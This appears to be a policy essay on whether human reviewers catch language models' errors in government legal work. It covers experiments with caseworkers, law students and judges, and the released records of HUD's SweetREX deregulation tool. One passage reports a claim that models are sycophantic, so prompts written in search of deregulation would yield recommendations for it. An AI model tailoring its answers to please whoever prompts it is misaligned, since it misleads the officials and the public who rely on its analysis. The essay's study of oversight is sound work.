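Models' mistakes on statutes would matter much less if officials reliably caught them before the agency acted. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills, and argues that the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

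Automation bias leads reviewers to accept a model's wrong answers, but they can also overrule right ones. To measure both errors, researchers have to know in advance which answers are wrong.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an agency's situation. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but don't decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the topics on errors that state agencies commonly make, and two experts confirmed the correct answer to each question.

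Of the 125 caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions with language models and controlled how many were wrong, so each of the 94 had a chatbot with a fixed accuracy between 53% and 100%.

On average, caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot got 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised the score to 57%.

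The average hides what happened when the chatbot was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
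| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The results for easy questions are the most worrying for an agency. Three-quarters of the caseworkers answered these correctly without help, but fewer than a third did when they saw a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though the drop was similar on the medium questions.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those with the best chatbots scored 76%, but would have scored about 96% or more by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was never wrong got only 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust.

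Both failures probably happened because the caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality.

The experiment tested only whether caseworkers could spot a wrong answer from their own knowledge, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other outside tools. An official who checks the clause in the regulation might do much better. The caseworkers also cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas an agency's own eligibility staff specialise and have more training.

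### Lawyers, judges and older risk scores

Trials of AI in legal work have mostly used law students, and have measured the quality of the finished work rather than how many planted errors people catch. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) assigned students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a product that retrieves legal sources) or without AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that there were 127 students. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

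The students still handed in some invented material. According to a 2025 summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. *Ready for Primetime*, a page from vLex, which owns Vincent AI, quotes the study's count of 11 hallucinations for o1-preview. That count includes only errors the students missed, so it doesn't show how many they caught. The tools date from 2024, and a newer model might produce fewer errors to catch.

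A later trial found that revising with AI can also make good legal work worse. In the trial, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 law students worked through a client's problem, some with AI and some without. Those who had used AI to synthesise the legal sources did better even on a later analysis that everyone had to write unaided. Then all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse because the students let the AI's output replace or weaken good answers they had already worked out.

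The best trial with real judges tested a fixed formula, an older kind of tool than a language model. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula scores each arrested person's risk from age and criminal history, and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation, and analysed 1,891 cases.

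Judges made the same decision as the formula in 69.9% of cases when they did not see its recommendation and in 75.5% when they did. Those who saw it still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. Seeing the recommendation did not make their decisions more accurate, as measured by whether people would skip court or commit a crime if released without bail. The formula alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required bail from people who would have done neither.

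These judges kept most of their independence, perhaps because they decide such cases all the time and a score comes with no reasoning for them to adopt. The trial is weak evidence on whether an official would notice that a model had left out a statutory exception, because an official can check the statute, while nobody can look up whether a particular person will come back to court.

Other research on predictive tools has also failed to find automation bias. In two experiments, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If reviewers in a benefits office behaved like this, they would miss more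 wrongful refusals among claimants from such minorities, and an overall error rate would not reveal the difference.

### What affects whether a reviewer notices

One factor is time. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 seconds without one. The chatbot gave them more to read but they spent no longer, so they presumably spent less time working out the answer themselves.

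Legal errors in fluent text take time to find. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experts marked models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. The experts found the errors, but one comment was that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the committee worried that it would fool less experienced practitioners.

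It may also matter whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the model's output. An official who has already read the file has something to compare the output with, but may then use the model only for reassurance. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. If the official and the model both miss the same exception, their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable than it is. The strong drafts that got worse in the Minnesota trial also suggest that people sometimes abandon their own view when they see a polished alternative.

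Presenting an answer as the default also affects whether people accept it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that participants readily kept text they only loosely agreed with because it was already in the editor. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default". An official who finds a finished refusal letter in a file is in much the same position, as are the referees in Nevada's pilot if they start from a model's draft.

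Reviewers may also accept a model's errors because disagreeing takes extra work. Suppose the official handling skippers' licences can accept a recommended refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it. With forty files left that afternoon, the official has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the law. The same problem can arise when staff review a long list of findings, as with HUD's spreadsheet of housing regulations. None of the trials described here varied the amount of work needed to disagree, so the size of this effect in legal work is unknown. An agency could still reduce it by requiring a short reason for every decision, including those that follow the model.

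Gosciak and colleagues discuss several other remedies but are not very confident in any of them. In earlier research, warnings about a chatbot's limits had little effect, and they can also make people distrust correct answers. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. Verbatim quotations from the rules look more promising because readers can check them, but only if they have the time and motivation. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible at all.

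Another approach is to have the model point to passages in the original document rather than replace it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on and found that AI highlighting within the text cut the time they needed by 30%. Highlighting keeps the original wording in front of the reader, but it can still miss the sentence that matters, and the time saved doesn't measure how often a reader would notice.

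### From the laboratory to a backlog

Several features of the caseworker experiment probably make its results too optimistic for a busy agency. Participants did not have to write prompts, and experts had selected the best suggestions. The questions were also multiple choice, which is easier for a chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues tested a real chatbot for caseworkers, built by the company Nava, on 89 of the questions in both forms. It got 85% right as multiple choice and 76% as open questions. Staff may also stop using a tool. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a 14-week pilot of the same kind of chatbot in Los Angeles, noted that use tended to decline.

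However, agency staff might catch more errors than the participants did, because they can look up the rule, know their own programme, and may have to answer for a bad decision. Almost 37% of the participants failed a demanding attention check, and it is hard to know whether officials with real claimants would be more careful or just as distracted. The size of the effects could therefore be quite different in an agency. People's trouble sensing when a fluent answer is wrong seems more likely to carry over, because a backlog would not make such errors easier to notice.

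A backlog mainly takes away the time staff need to look things up. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool, Consult, that reportedly sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is under two seconds per response, so they can't have reread them all. Checking a sample may be enough for a summary of themes, but it would not protect a claimant whose file was outside the sample.

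New Zealand's government hopes that AI will compensate for a much smaller public service. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang (2026) similarly argue that model output is cheap but organisations have to budget for people to check it. An agency that adopts a model to cut staff may lose the people it needs for that checking.

### Whether a review requirement can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty tools without fixing them.

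The second flaw is that requiring human review can help an agency justify using a tool that makes serious errors. When critics object, the agency replies that an official will make every final decision. This satisfies the policy, so the tool goes into use without anyone having shown that the official can catch the errors. When a claimant is wrongly refused, the official who signed the letter takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier. Without the reassurance of a human check, the agency might have had to fix the tool or give it up.

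Green wrote before ChatGPT, about older algorithms. The caseworker experiment is evidence that the first flaw also applies to language models, at least when reviewers cannot look anything up.

Some evidence suggests that review can work if an agency designs and measures it, in which case this is an argument only against careless review. The Dane County judges made better decisions than the formula did, but they did equally well without it. The Polish examiners found the errors in the models' answers, but they were experts whose whole task was to find fault.

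Green does not reject review altogether, and discusses improvements such as having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green's main proposal is to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then have a say in whether it goes ahead. Someone who believes in well-designed review should have little objection to providing evidence, but may still disagree that an agency must do so before it starts using the tool.

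Green's argument seems stronger. If reviewers cannot sense how accurate a model is, their confidence in it is almost useless as evidence of its accuracy, and a low rate of overrulings could mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking. The agency needs a test with known errors. It could take closed licence files, attach correct recommendations to most of them, and attach to the rest a refusal that ignores the five-year exception in the Charter Boats Act. It would then count how many bad refusals the staff catch and how many correct recommendations they overturn. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that agencies could use their experimental design for such evaluations.

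### Limiting use to what staff can check

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that agencies should limit their use of models to what their staff can properly review. If a team can check only ten draft analyses a week, a model that produces two hundred is no more useful to it than one that produces ten. The amount of review should also depend on how serious a mistake would be, so senior staff would do an additional check of work that shapes the substance of a regulation.

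Ascher would also rule out using a model for tasks where checking the answer takes about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading the decision. But to check that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer would have to repeat the original task of finding and reading that precedent.

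This principle excludes some of the uses agencies would find most attractive. An official can check a model's claim that a certain section authorises a rule by reading the section, which takes a few minutes. To confirm a claim that no statute authorises the rule, the official has to search the statutes again. A search system with measured recall would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Summaries of public comments are harder to verify. There may be thousands of significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency leaves one unanswered, but a full check would mean reading every comment. Ascher suggests that an agency could instead run the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis, or check whether the model's summary of new comments includes a sample that staff have independently judged significant. If neither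 is feasible, the agency may have to avoid using the model.

Even staff with enough time may become complacent and approve whatever the model produces. Ascher also worries that relying on models for preparatory research could erode officials' ability to analyse a problem, and quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The Minnesota trial is somewhat reassuring, since early use of AI improved the students' later unaided work. But the students did only a short sequence of tasks, while an official might use a model every day for years.

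## Released documents on the tool that reviewed US housing regulations

In 2025 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried a tool that suggested which regulations to delete and relied on staff to catch its mistakes. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) built it and named it SweetREX, after its main developer, Christopher Sweet. DOGE pitched it as an "AI solution for regulation extermination" and also called it the "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool".

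The legal nonprofit Democracy Forward, which opposes much of the administration's use of AI, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes an early batch in which the instructions to staff mentioned only "the system", so the group had to infer that AI was involved. A fuller set, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, includes the guide for reviewers and DOGE's slides. The guide and slides are good evidence of what DOGE asked the model and the staff to do, but much weaker evidence of how well the tool worked, because many of the slides promote it.

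### From a citation to a draft rule

A US regulation carries an authority citation, a note listing the laws under which the agency issued it. SweetREX took these citations from the online Code of Federal Regulations and fetched the text of each cited statute from the official US Code website. For each section it analysed, the model received the statutes cited for the whole part (a group of related sections) and any cited specifically for that section.

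This meant that the model could work from the current wording of a statute instead of from memory, but it also made the analysis depend on the citations. DOGE's example, a set of ethics rules for HUD employees, cites statutes but also executive orders and other regulations, which are not in the US Code. DOGE's list of inputs doesn't include court rulings or agency manuals either. If a statute required a rule but was missing from the citation, the model would probably conclude that the rule wasn't required. The Stanford tool STARA avoids this problem by searching an entire legal code.

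According to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, Sweet told colleagues that the tool mainly used Google's Gemini models. DOGE wrote more than 8,000 words of prompts to enforce Executive Order 14219, President Trump's 2025 order on repealing regulations. *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* (Elliott, 2026) reports that HUD has withheld the prompts. One slide has only its title left, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", which is weak evidence that DOGE told the model to be strict with regulations.

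The model's results went into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row had a summary of the section, the most relevant statutory passages, and a recommendation, with reasons, to keep, delete or partly delete the section. It also had the number of words that any deletion would remove.

Once staff had added their responses, a legal team would upload the spreadsheet. The software would then produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of both a proposed rule and a direct final rule. Lawyers would edit these and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations. After the public comment period, the software would group the comments by argument. Staff would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and a draft would arrive by email within minutes. DOGE's slides date the comment software to August 2025 and the final-rule software to September, so at least part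 of this process was still a plan when DOGE presented it.

### Nine criteria and one yes-or-no question

DOGE gave the model nine criteria for finding fault with a regulation. It attributed them to the executive order and to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. They mix several kinds of question:

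| | What the criterion flags | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule has no clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal |
| 2 | The rule raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | Legal |
| 3 | Congress gave away legislative power without a guiding principle | Legal (delegation) |
| 4 | The rule addresses a major issue without clear authorisation | Legal (major questions) |
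| 5 | Costs to private parties appear to outweigh public benefits | Policy |
| 6 | The rule unjustifiably impedes innovation or economic development | Policy |
| 7 | The rule unduly burdens small or private businesses | Policy |
| 8 | The rule merely restates the statute | Drafting |
| 9 | The rule treats people differently by race, whatever its intent | Partly legal, partly policy |

A model could at least try to answer the first four questions from legal texts, though they are hard for lawyers too. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department employee who said that *Loper Bright* only vaguely describes the ways Congress can delegate authority to an agency, and that it is "infeasible" for a model to make reasoned judgements about it. That may be too pessimistic, since nobody has published a test of current models on this question.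 But the difficulty is real, because sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the choice to the agency, and a model looking for overreach could easily mistake that choice for a violation.

Statutory text doesn't contain the information needed to apply the next three criteria. DOGE describes them as matters of "high-level policy", and a rule can fail them and still be lawful. Judging whether a rule costs more than it is worth requires estimates of how many people it affects, what it costs them and what harm it prevents. DOGE promised "basic economic impact" in the draft documents, with complex analysis to follow in a month or so, so the tool was flagging rules for excessive cost before it had that analysis.

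The eighth criterion, whether a regulation only repeats a statute, also doesn't concern lawfulness. Deleting such a regulation leaves the statutory duty in place, though people who rely on the regulation may no longer notice the duty. The ninth starts as a simple search for certain wording, but it doesn't address the constitutional question of whether the government may use that wording.

The first column staff had to review in each row was headed "Statutorily Required" and contained a yes or a no. A no meant that the tool recommended deleting the whole section, although the lack of a statutory requirement is not one of the nine criteria. The instructions to staff describe a section marked "no" as one that "lacks a statutory basis", which is a different and much more serious finding.

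The column shows "no" both for a rule that a statute authorises and for a rule that it forbids. If an agency dropped an authorised first-aid rule under the hypothetical Charter Boats Act because of that "no", it would be making a policy choice without finding out whether the course prevents deaths or whether skippers can afford it.

An example in the guide suggests that the column may not have had a consistent meaning. In that example, the tool recommends keeping a section, and the visible part of its explanation cites a provision of farm law "authorizing" something. So the model may sometimes have answered "yes" when a statute merely permitted a rule. If so, the tool would recommend removing fewer lawful rules than the column's heading implies, but staff would wrongly think that the agency had to keep rules that were only permitted. If the meaning changed from row to row, staff couldn't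 safely act on either answer. The withheld prompts would presumably show which meaning DOGE intended.

### One row of the spreadsheet

Langmack, a DOGE member at HUD, circulated the instructions in May and June 2025, eventually with a master spreadsheet and ten others for different parts of the department (Langmack 2025). The later reviewer guide takes its examples from farm regulations. One is section 993.48, a "general compliance statement". The tool apparently found no statute that even implicitly made it necessary, so the answer under "Statutorily Required" is no.

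The reviewer fills in the yellow cells of the row, the only ones the software reads back, and first chooses one of three responses. "Agree" deletes the section, and the reviewer then recommends a type of rule for the repeal, adds a contact email and moves on to the next row. "Exclude" takes the section out of the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covers it.

A reviewer who chooses "Disagree" keeps the section but has to write about three or four sentences on why its subject is essential to the agency's mission, the agency's statutory obligations or the integrity of the programme. The reviewer then decides whether to delete any part of the section. The guide's example is a sugar regulation in which the tool has marked two paragraphs on penalties for deletion. To keep a marked paragraph, the reviewer enters its number in an "Elimination Reversal" column and writes another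 three or four sentences.

The work is quite different when the tool recommends keeping a section:

| Tool's answer to "Statutorily Required" | What the reviewer wants | Reasons to write | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Delete | None | Choose the type of rule and add an email |
| No | Keep | 3–4 sentences | Check for parts to delete |
| Yes | Keep | None | Check for parts to delete |
| Yes | Delete | About 1 sentence | Choose the type of rule and add an email |

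In the oddest case, shown in the last row, the instructions let a reviewer recommend in one sentence that the agency delete a section the tool has found to be required. The reviewer can do this because they think the tool is wrong or for "another reason". If the tool is right, the agency has no power to drop the rule, so this is the deletion most likely to break the law.

The last cells in the row are for policy leads and counsel to record that they have finished their reviews. But according to the guide, the software "does not refer to these", so it would draft a repeal from a row that no lawyer had approved. The legal team uploads the spreadsheet and edits the drafts, which should prevent this.

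The software puts the explanations in the yellow cells into the draft rule. When a reviewer agrees without comment, the reasons in the draft presumably come from the model's explanation. A later version of the instructions usefully asks reviewers to explain when they accept a recommendation for reasons other than the model's, but a reviewer who hasn't thought about the reasons would still leave the cell blank.

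### How an accurate model could still delete too much

The instructions to staff describe the proposed deletions as "the default case". This could bias the results toward deletion even if the model never misread a statute.

Suppose staff review 1,000 sections that statutes authorise but don't require, and the tool correctly answers "no" for each one. With plenty of time, the staff would keep 800 and delete 200. But if they are in a hurry, they might click "agree" on one in ten of the sections they would have kept, because disagreeing means writing a paragraph. The agency then proposes to delete 280 sections, including 80 that its own staff would have kept with more time. Haste doesn't make staff keep sections they would have deleted, because agreeing with a deletion is already the easiest response.

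If a rule instead stayed unless someone wrote a paragraph against it, the same rate of carelessness would leave 20 unwanted rules in place. The one-in-ten rate is invented, so the size of the effect is much more doubtful than its direction.

Other features of the process also gave reviewers reasons to accept deletions. DOGE's team planned to review any changes that staff suggested, with lawyers joining "at times" when available, so a reviewer who kept many sections could expect to defend those choices. DOGE also advertised the tool as an easy way for agencies to meet a requirement to cut ten rules for each new one. An official whose department is short of its quota has a reason, unrelated to the section itself, to agree to a deletion.

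The model may also have added to the bias from the form. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that models are sycophantic, so prompts written in search of deregulation would tend to produce recommendations for it. Parikh's tests on wording make this plausible, but whether it happened here is unknown.

One reasonable argument for deleting rules by default is that officials who run a programme may be inclined to defend its rules, and that old rules tend to stay because nobody has to justify keeping them. Making staff explain why a rule is essential could counteract this, but it would be enough to ask for equally long explanations for keeping and deleting rules. DOGE asked for a longer explanation for keeping a rule, whereas administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for repealing one.

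### The time-saving table

DOGE claimed that its software would increase output 15-fold and save 93% of the hours that lawyers spend on each regulatory section. The supporting table is garbled in the released scan. These are the figures that can be read:

| Task | Hours for lawyers alone | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rulemaking documents | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer 100,000+ comments | 10 | 0.2 |
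| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total, as scanned | 30 | 1.2 |

DOGE's claim exactly matches a fall from 36 hours to 2.4, but not one from 30 hours to 1.2, which would be a 25-fold gain and a 96% saving. The scan shows only zeros in the table's column for researching what statutes require. If the true entries there were 6 hours and 1.2 hours, the totals would be 36 and 2.4 hours.

FedScoop gives 36 and 2.4 hours as the time needed for comments alone, but these figures are more likely to be the totals for all the tasks. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), which carries a report by the Lever, describes the tool as able to process more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour. That fits the 0.2 hours in the table, not 2.4.

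Whichever figures are right, the baseline is not believable. A team that dealt with 100,000 comments in 10 hours would spend about a third of a second on each, and even 36 hours would allow only 1.3 seconds. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. Counting the time per section is also strange, because the public comments on a whole proposed rule, which may cover dozens of sections.

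If the baseline is too low, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed. The more serious problem is that only twelve minutes remain for checking, which is enough to skim a list of arguments but far too little to find out whether the software left out an important one. DOGE doesn't seem to have measured these times, because the table gives August 1 and September 1 as the dates for the comment and final-rule software.

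### What DOGE had claimed by July 2025

The Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation dated July 1, 2025, and interviewed officials who knew about the plans. According to the presentation, excerpted in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, HUD had used the tool to complete "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations". DOGE planned to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to find about 100,000 worth cutting.

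Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, and perhaps more than 1,000. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reported that DOGE had already removed 1,083 regulations. That is incorrect, because the figure counts decisions on sections, recorded in a spreadsheet. Those decisions did not repeal any regulations, and some may have been to keep a section. To finish 1,083 sections in two weeks, HUD would have had to decide on more than 100 every working day.

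One of the HUD employees said that the tool had made several errors. In a couple of places, it reported that a regulation's language went beyond the statute, but the model had misread the language and the regulation was correct. These were false alarms on the first of the nine criteria. STARA made a related mistake when it confused one power over unemployment benefits with another.

This account is first-hand and specific, but it comes from one anonymous person and gives little indication of how often the tool was wrong. A couple of errors would be much more worrying among 50 sections than among 1,000. The employee could also only describe errors that somebody had noticed.

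Neither DOGE nor HUD has published a systematic audit of the tool's errors. DOGE's slides compare the tool with an unnamed "other AI" on 13 features, none of which is accuracy. They list DOGE's tool as having all 13 and the other AI as having none.

The completed spreadsheets alone wouldn't be enough to measure how accurately the tool read the statute. A reviewer who thinks the tool read it correctly but wants to keep the rule has to select "disagree", just like a reviewer who has found a misreading, so the number of disagreements would mix legal errors with policy choices. A high number of agreements might mean only that staff were short of time. An audit would need labels from lawyers who hadn't seen the tool's answers. It would also have to cover sections that the tool recommended keeping, since staff had less reason to question those.

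### The January 2026 target

Thubron, in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, reports that the timetable in DOGE's presentation gave agencies until September 1, 2025 to list the rules they would delete. DOGE would then combine the lists into one covering half of all federal regulations. The work was to finish in time to "Relaunch America" on January 20, 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. DOGE predicted savings of $1.5 trillion a year.

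*Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* (Bravender, 2025) quotes the DOGE presentation's statement that "50% of all federal regulations can be eliminated". At the time, the tool's reported work at HUD covered about 0.5% of the 200,000 regulations, so the 50% figure was more of a target than a finding.

The government very probably missed this target. No public record shows agencies repealing anything like 100,000 rules by the deadline. Repeals usually go through notice and comment, so a cut on that scale would have been obvious in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. The White House had also been less committed to the plan than DOGE's timetable suggested, and a spokesperson said in July 2025 that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit".

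A smaller effect is harder to rule out, because the released documents don't show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, FedScoop reported in 2026. In the Federal Register, a repeal that began as a row in the spreadsheet can look the same as any other. Nobody has publicly traced a HUD rule to SweetREX, and HUD didn't answer FedScoop's question about whether it had deployed the tool.

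HUD's public inventory of its AI uses doesn't list SweetREX. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, by the department's chief AI officer (Sidle, 2025), describes how a system gets onto the inventory. The technology office reviews the request, a risk team checks whether the system could affect things such as people's benefits, rights or safety, and a technical committee decides whether to approve it. Systems that could have such effects must meet extra requirements, including testing before deployment, unless the department grants a temporary waiver.

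HUD may therefore never have formally adopted the tool, or it may have used the tool outside this process. The second explanation is plausible because Langmack was circulating the spreadsheets in May and June 2025, before HUD reconvened its AI governance board in July and before the September compliance plan. HUD might also have decided that a tool for internal recommendations didn't need its own entry. If HUD did use the tool outside this process, the tool didn't go through the step most likely to have produced a test of its accuracy.

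### The case for the tool

DOGE answers most of these objections by saying that people stayed in charge. In its slides, it promises that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions" and tells staff that they have full control over which regulations stay. A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the aim was "not to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff" but to add to it. DOGE also said four of its lawyers had vetted and endorsed the tool.

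The released papers support this as a description of the formal process. Staff could reverse any recommendation, lawyers would edit every draft, and the employee's account of the misreadings shows that reviewers caught some errors. But formal control is useful only if people have the time and knowledge to exercise it. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment were also free to reject a chatbot's suggestions, and wrong ones still misled many of them. HUD's reviewers had the advantage of knowing their own programmes and being able to look up the law, but there was also a quota, and the form made agreeing with a recommendation the least work.

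Supporters of deregulation make a stronger case based on scale. There are far too many federal regulations for staff to compare with their statutes by hand, so duplicated and outdated rules can survive for years. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to sifting through these regulations and showing staff where to look. James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief attorney, said that an administration has only a few years and that AI is a logical way to get more done in that time.

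This is a good argument for using a model to search regulations, but a weaker one for SweetREX, which also put a recommended deletion in the row as the default. San Francisco used STARA to find and list its commissions, and left decisions about their future to people. A similar tool for HUD could show the statutory passages behind each section, mark the section as required, authorised or forbidden, and leave the recommendation blank. Staff would work somewhat more slowly than promised, but they would have to form their own view.

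The foundation itself is cautious about the later stages. It asks whether having a model summarize public comments and an official check the summary would count as meaningful consideration of them. It also points out that a judge who issues an opinion with invented material can withdraw and correct it, while an agency is usually held to the reasoning it published with a final rule. A court could therefore strike down the whole repeal over a small error that would have been easy to fix in the spreadsheet, which is a risk even for people who want the rule gone.

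## Reports and disclosures on other pilots in reviewing and drafting rules

HUD's tool was one of several attempts to have software read or write regulations in bulk. The governments behind the others have published many estimates of the words, hours and dollars they would save, but almost nothing on how often the software was right. The only accuracy figure comes from a private legal group's Nondelegation Project.

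### Clearing out dead text

In November 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule correcting mistakes in its regulations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020) reported that HHS had found them with an automated process, and that the rule fixed nearly 100 citations as well as misspellings and other errors. According to HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020), the changes were "non-substantive".

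Correcting cross-references is one of the safest jobs for a text-reading tool, because anyone can check a reference by looking it up. But HHS still had to correct the clean-up rule a month later. *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative; Correction* (2020) replaces, among other changes, a reference to section 423.858 with one to section 422.858. It isn't clear whether software or a person got the digit wrong, but the error got through a review meant to fix wrong references.

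In 2023, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*. It recommends practices for using these tools to find rules that are outdated, redundant or overlapping, or that contain typos or bad cross-references. Fox News reported that the draft advised agencies to start with redundant rules and small errors, and to disclose any use of AI.

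Ohio had begun a bigger clean-up in 2020, using a tool called RegExplorer from the consultancy Deloitte. Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024) describes how officials uploaded the state's regulations and asked the tool to identify outdated and duplicate sections. At the launch, Chow (2020) reported that staff would review the results themselves and that the state had capped the cost at $1.2 million. Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024) gives references to telegraphs and cassette tapes as typical targets.

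The lieutenant governor's office credited the analysis with removing 2.2 million words from a code of about 17.4 million by the end of 2023. The goal of removing 5 million by mid-2025 came partly from a 2022 law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024) says the law required agencies to cut regulations by 30% within three years. Some of the cuts would therefore presumably have happened without the tool.

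The state's projected savings are harder to interpret. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Husted, Sen. Wilson and Rep. Hall Announce "Innovate the Code"* (2021) puts them at about $44 million and 58,000 hours of labour over ten years, for a bill that grew out of the project. If all the money came from reduced labour, each hour would be worth about $760, so most of it must come from other sources. The number of words removed also doesn't measure accuracy, since it would include any paragraph deleted by mistake as well as obsolete text such as references to telegraphs.

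Jon Husted, who led the Ohio project and is now a US senator, has introduced a bill for a similar review of federal regulations. According to Office of Senator Jon Husted (2025), the tool would make no automatic cuts and would refer old or repetitive text to experts at the agency that issued it. This is a sensible division of labour for text that is no longer in use, but it is less reassuring for a rule that still is, where the experts would have to work out what the statute allows.

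### Virginia's review of its whole code

In 2025, Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management hired a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, on a three-month, $150,000 contract, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025). Vulcan's co-founder told Route Fifty, for *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), that the company put the state's regulations, statutes and case law into one database. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, then matched each provision to the law behind it and determined whether the statute itself imposed a requirement or left the matter to the agency.

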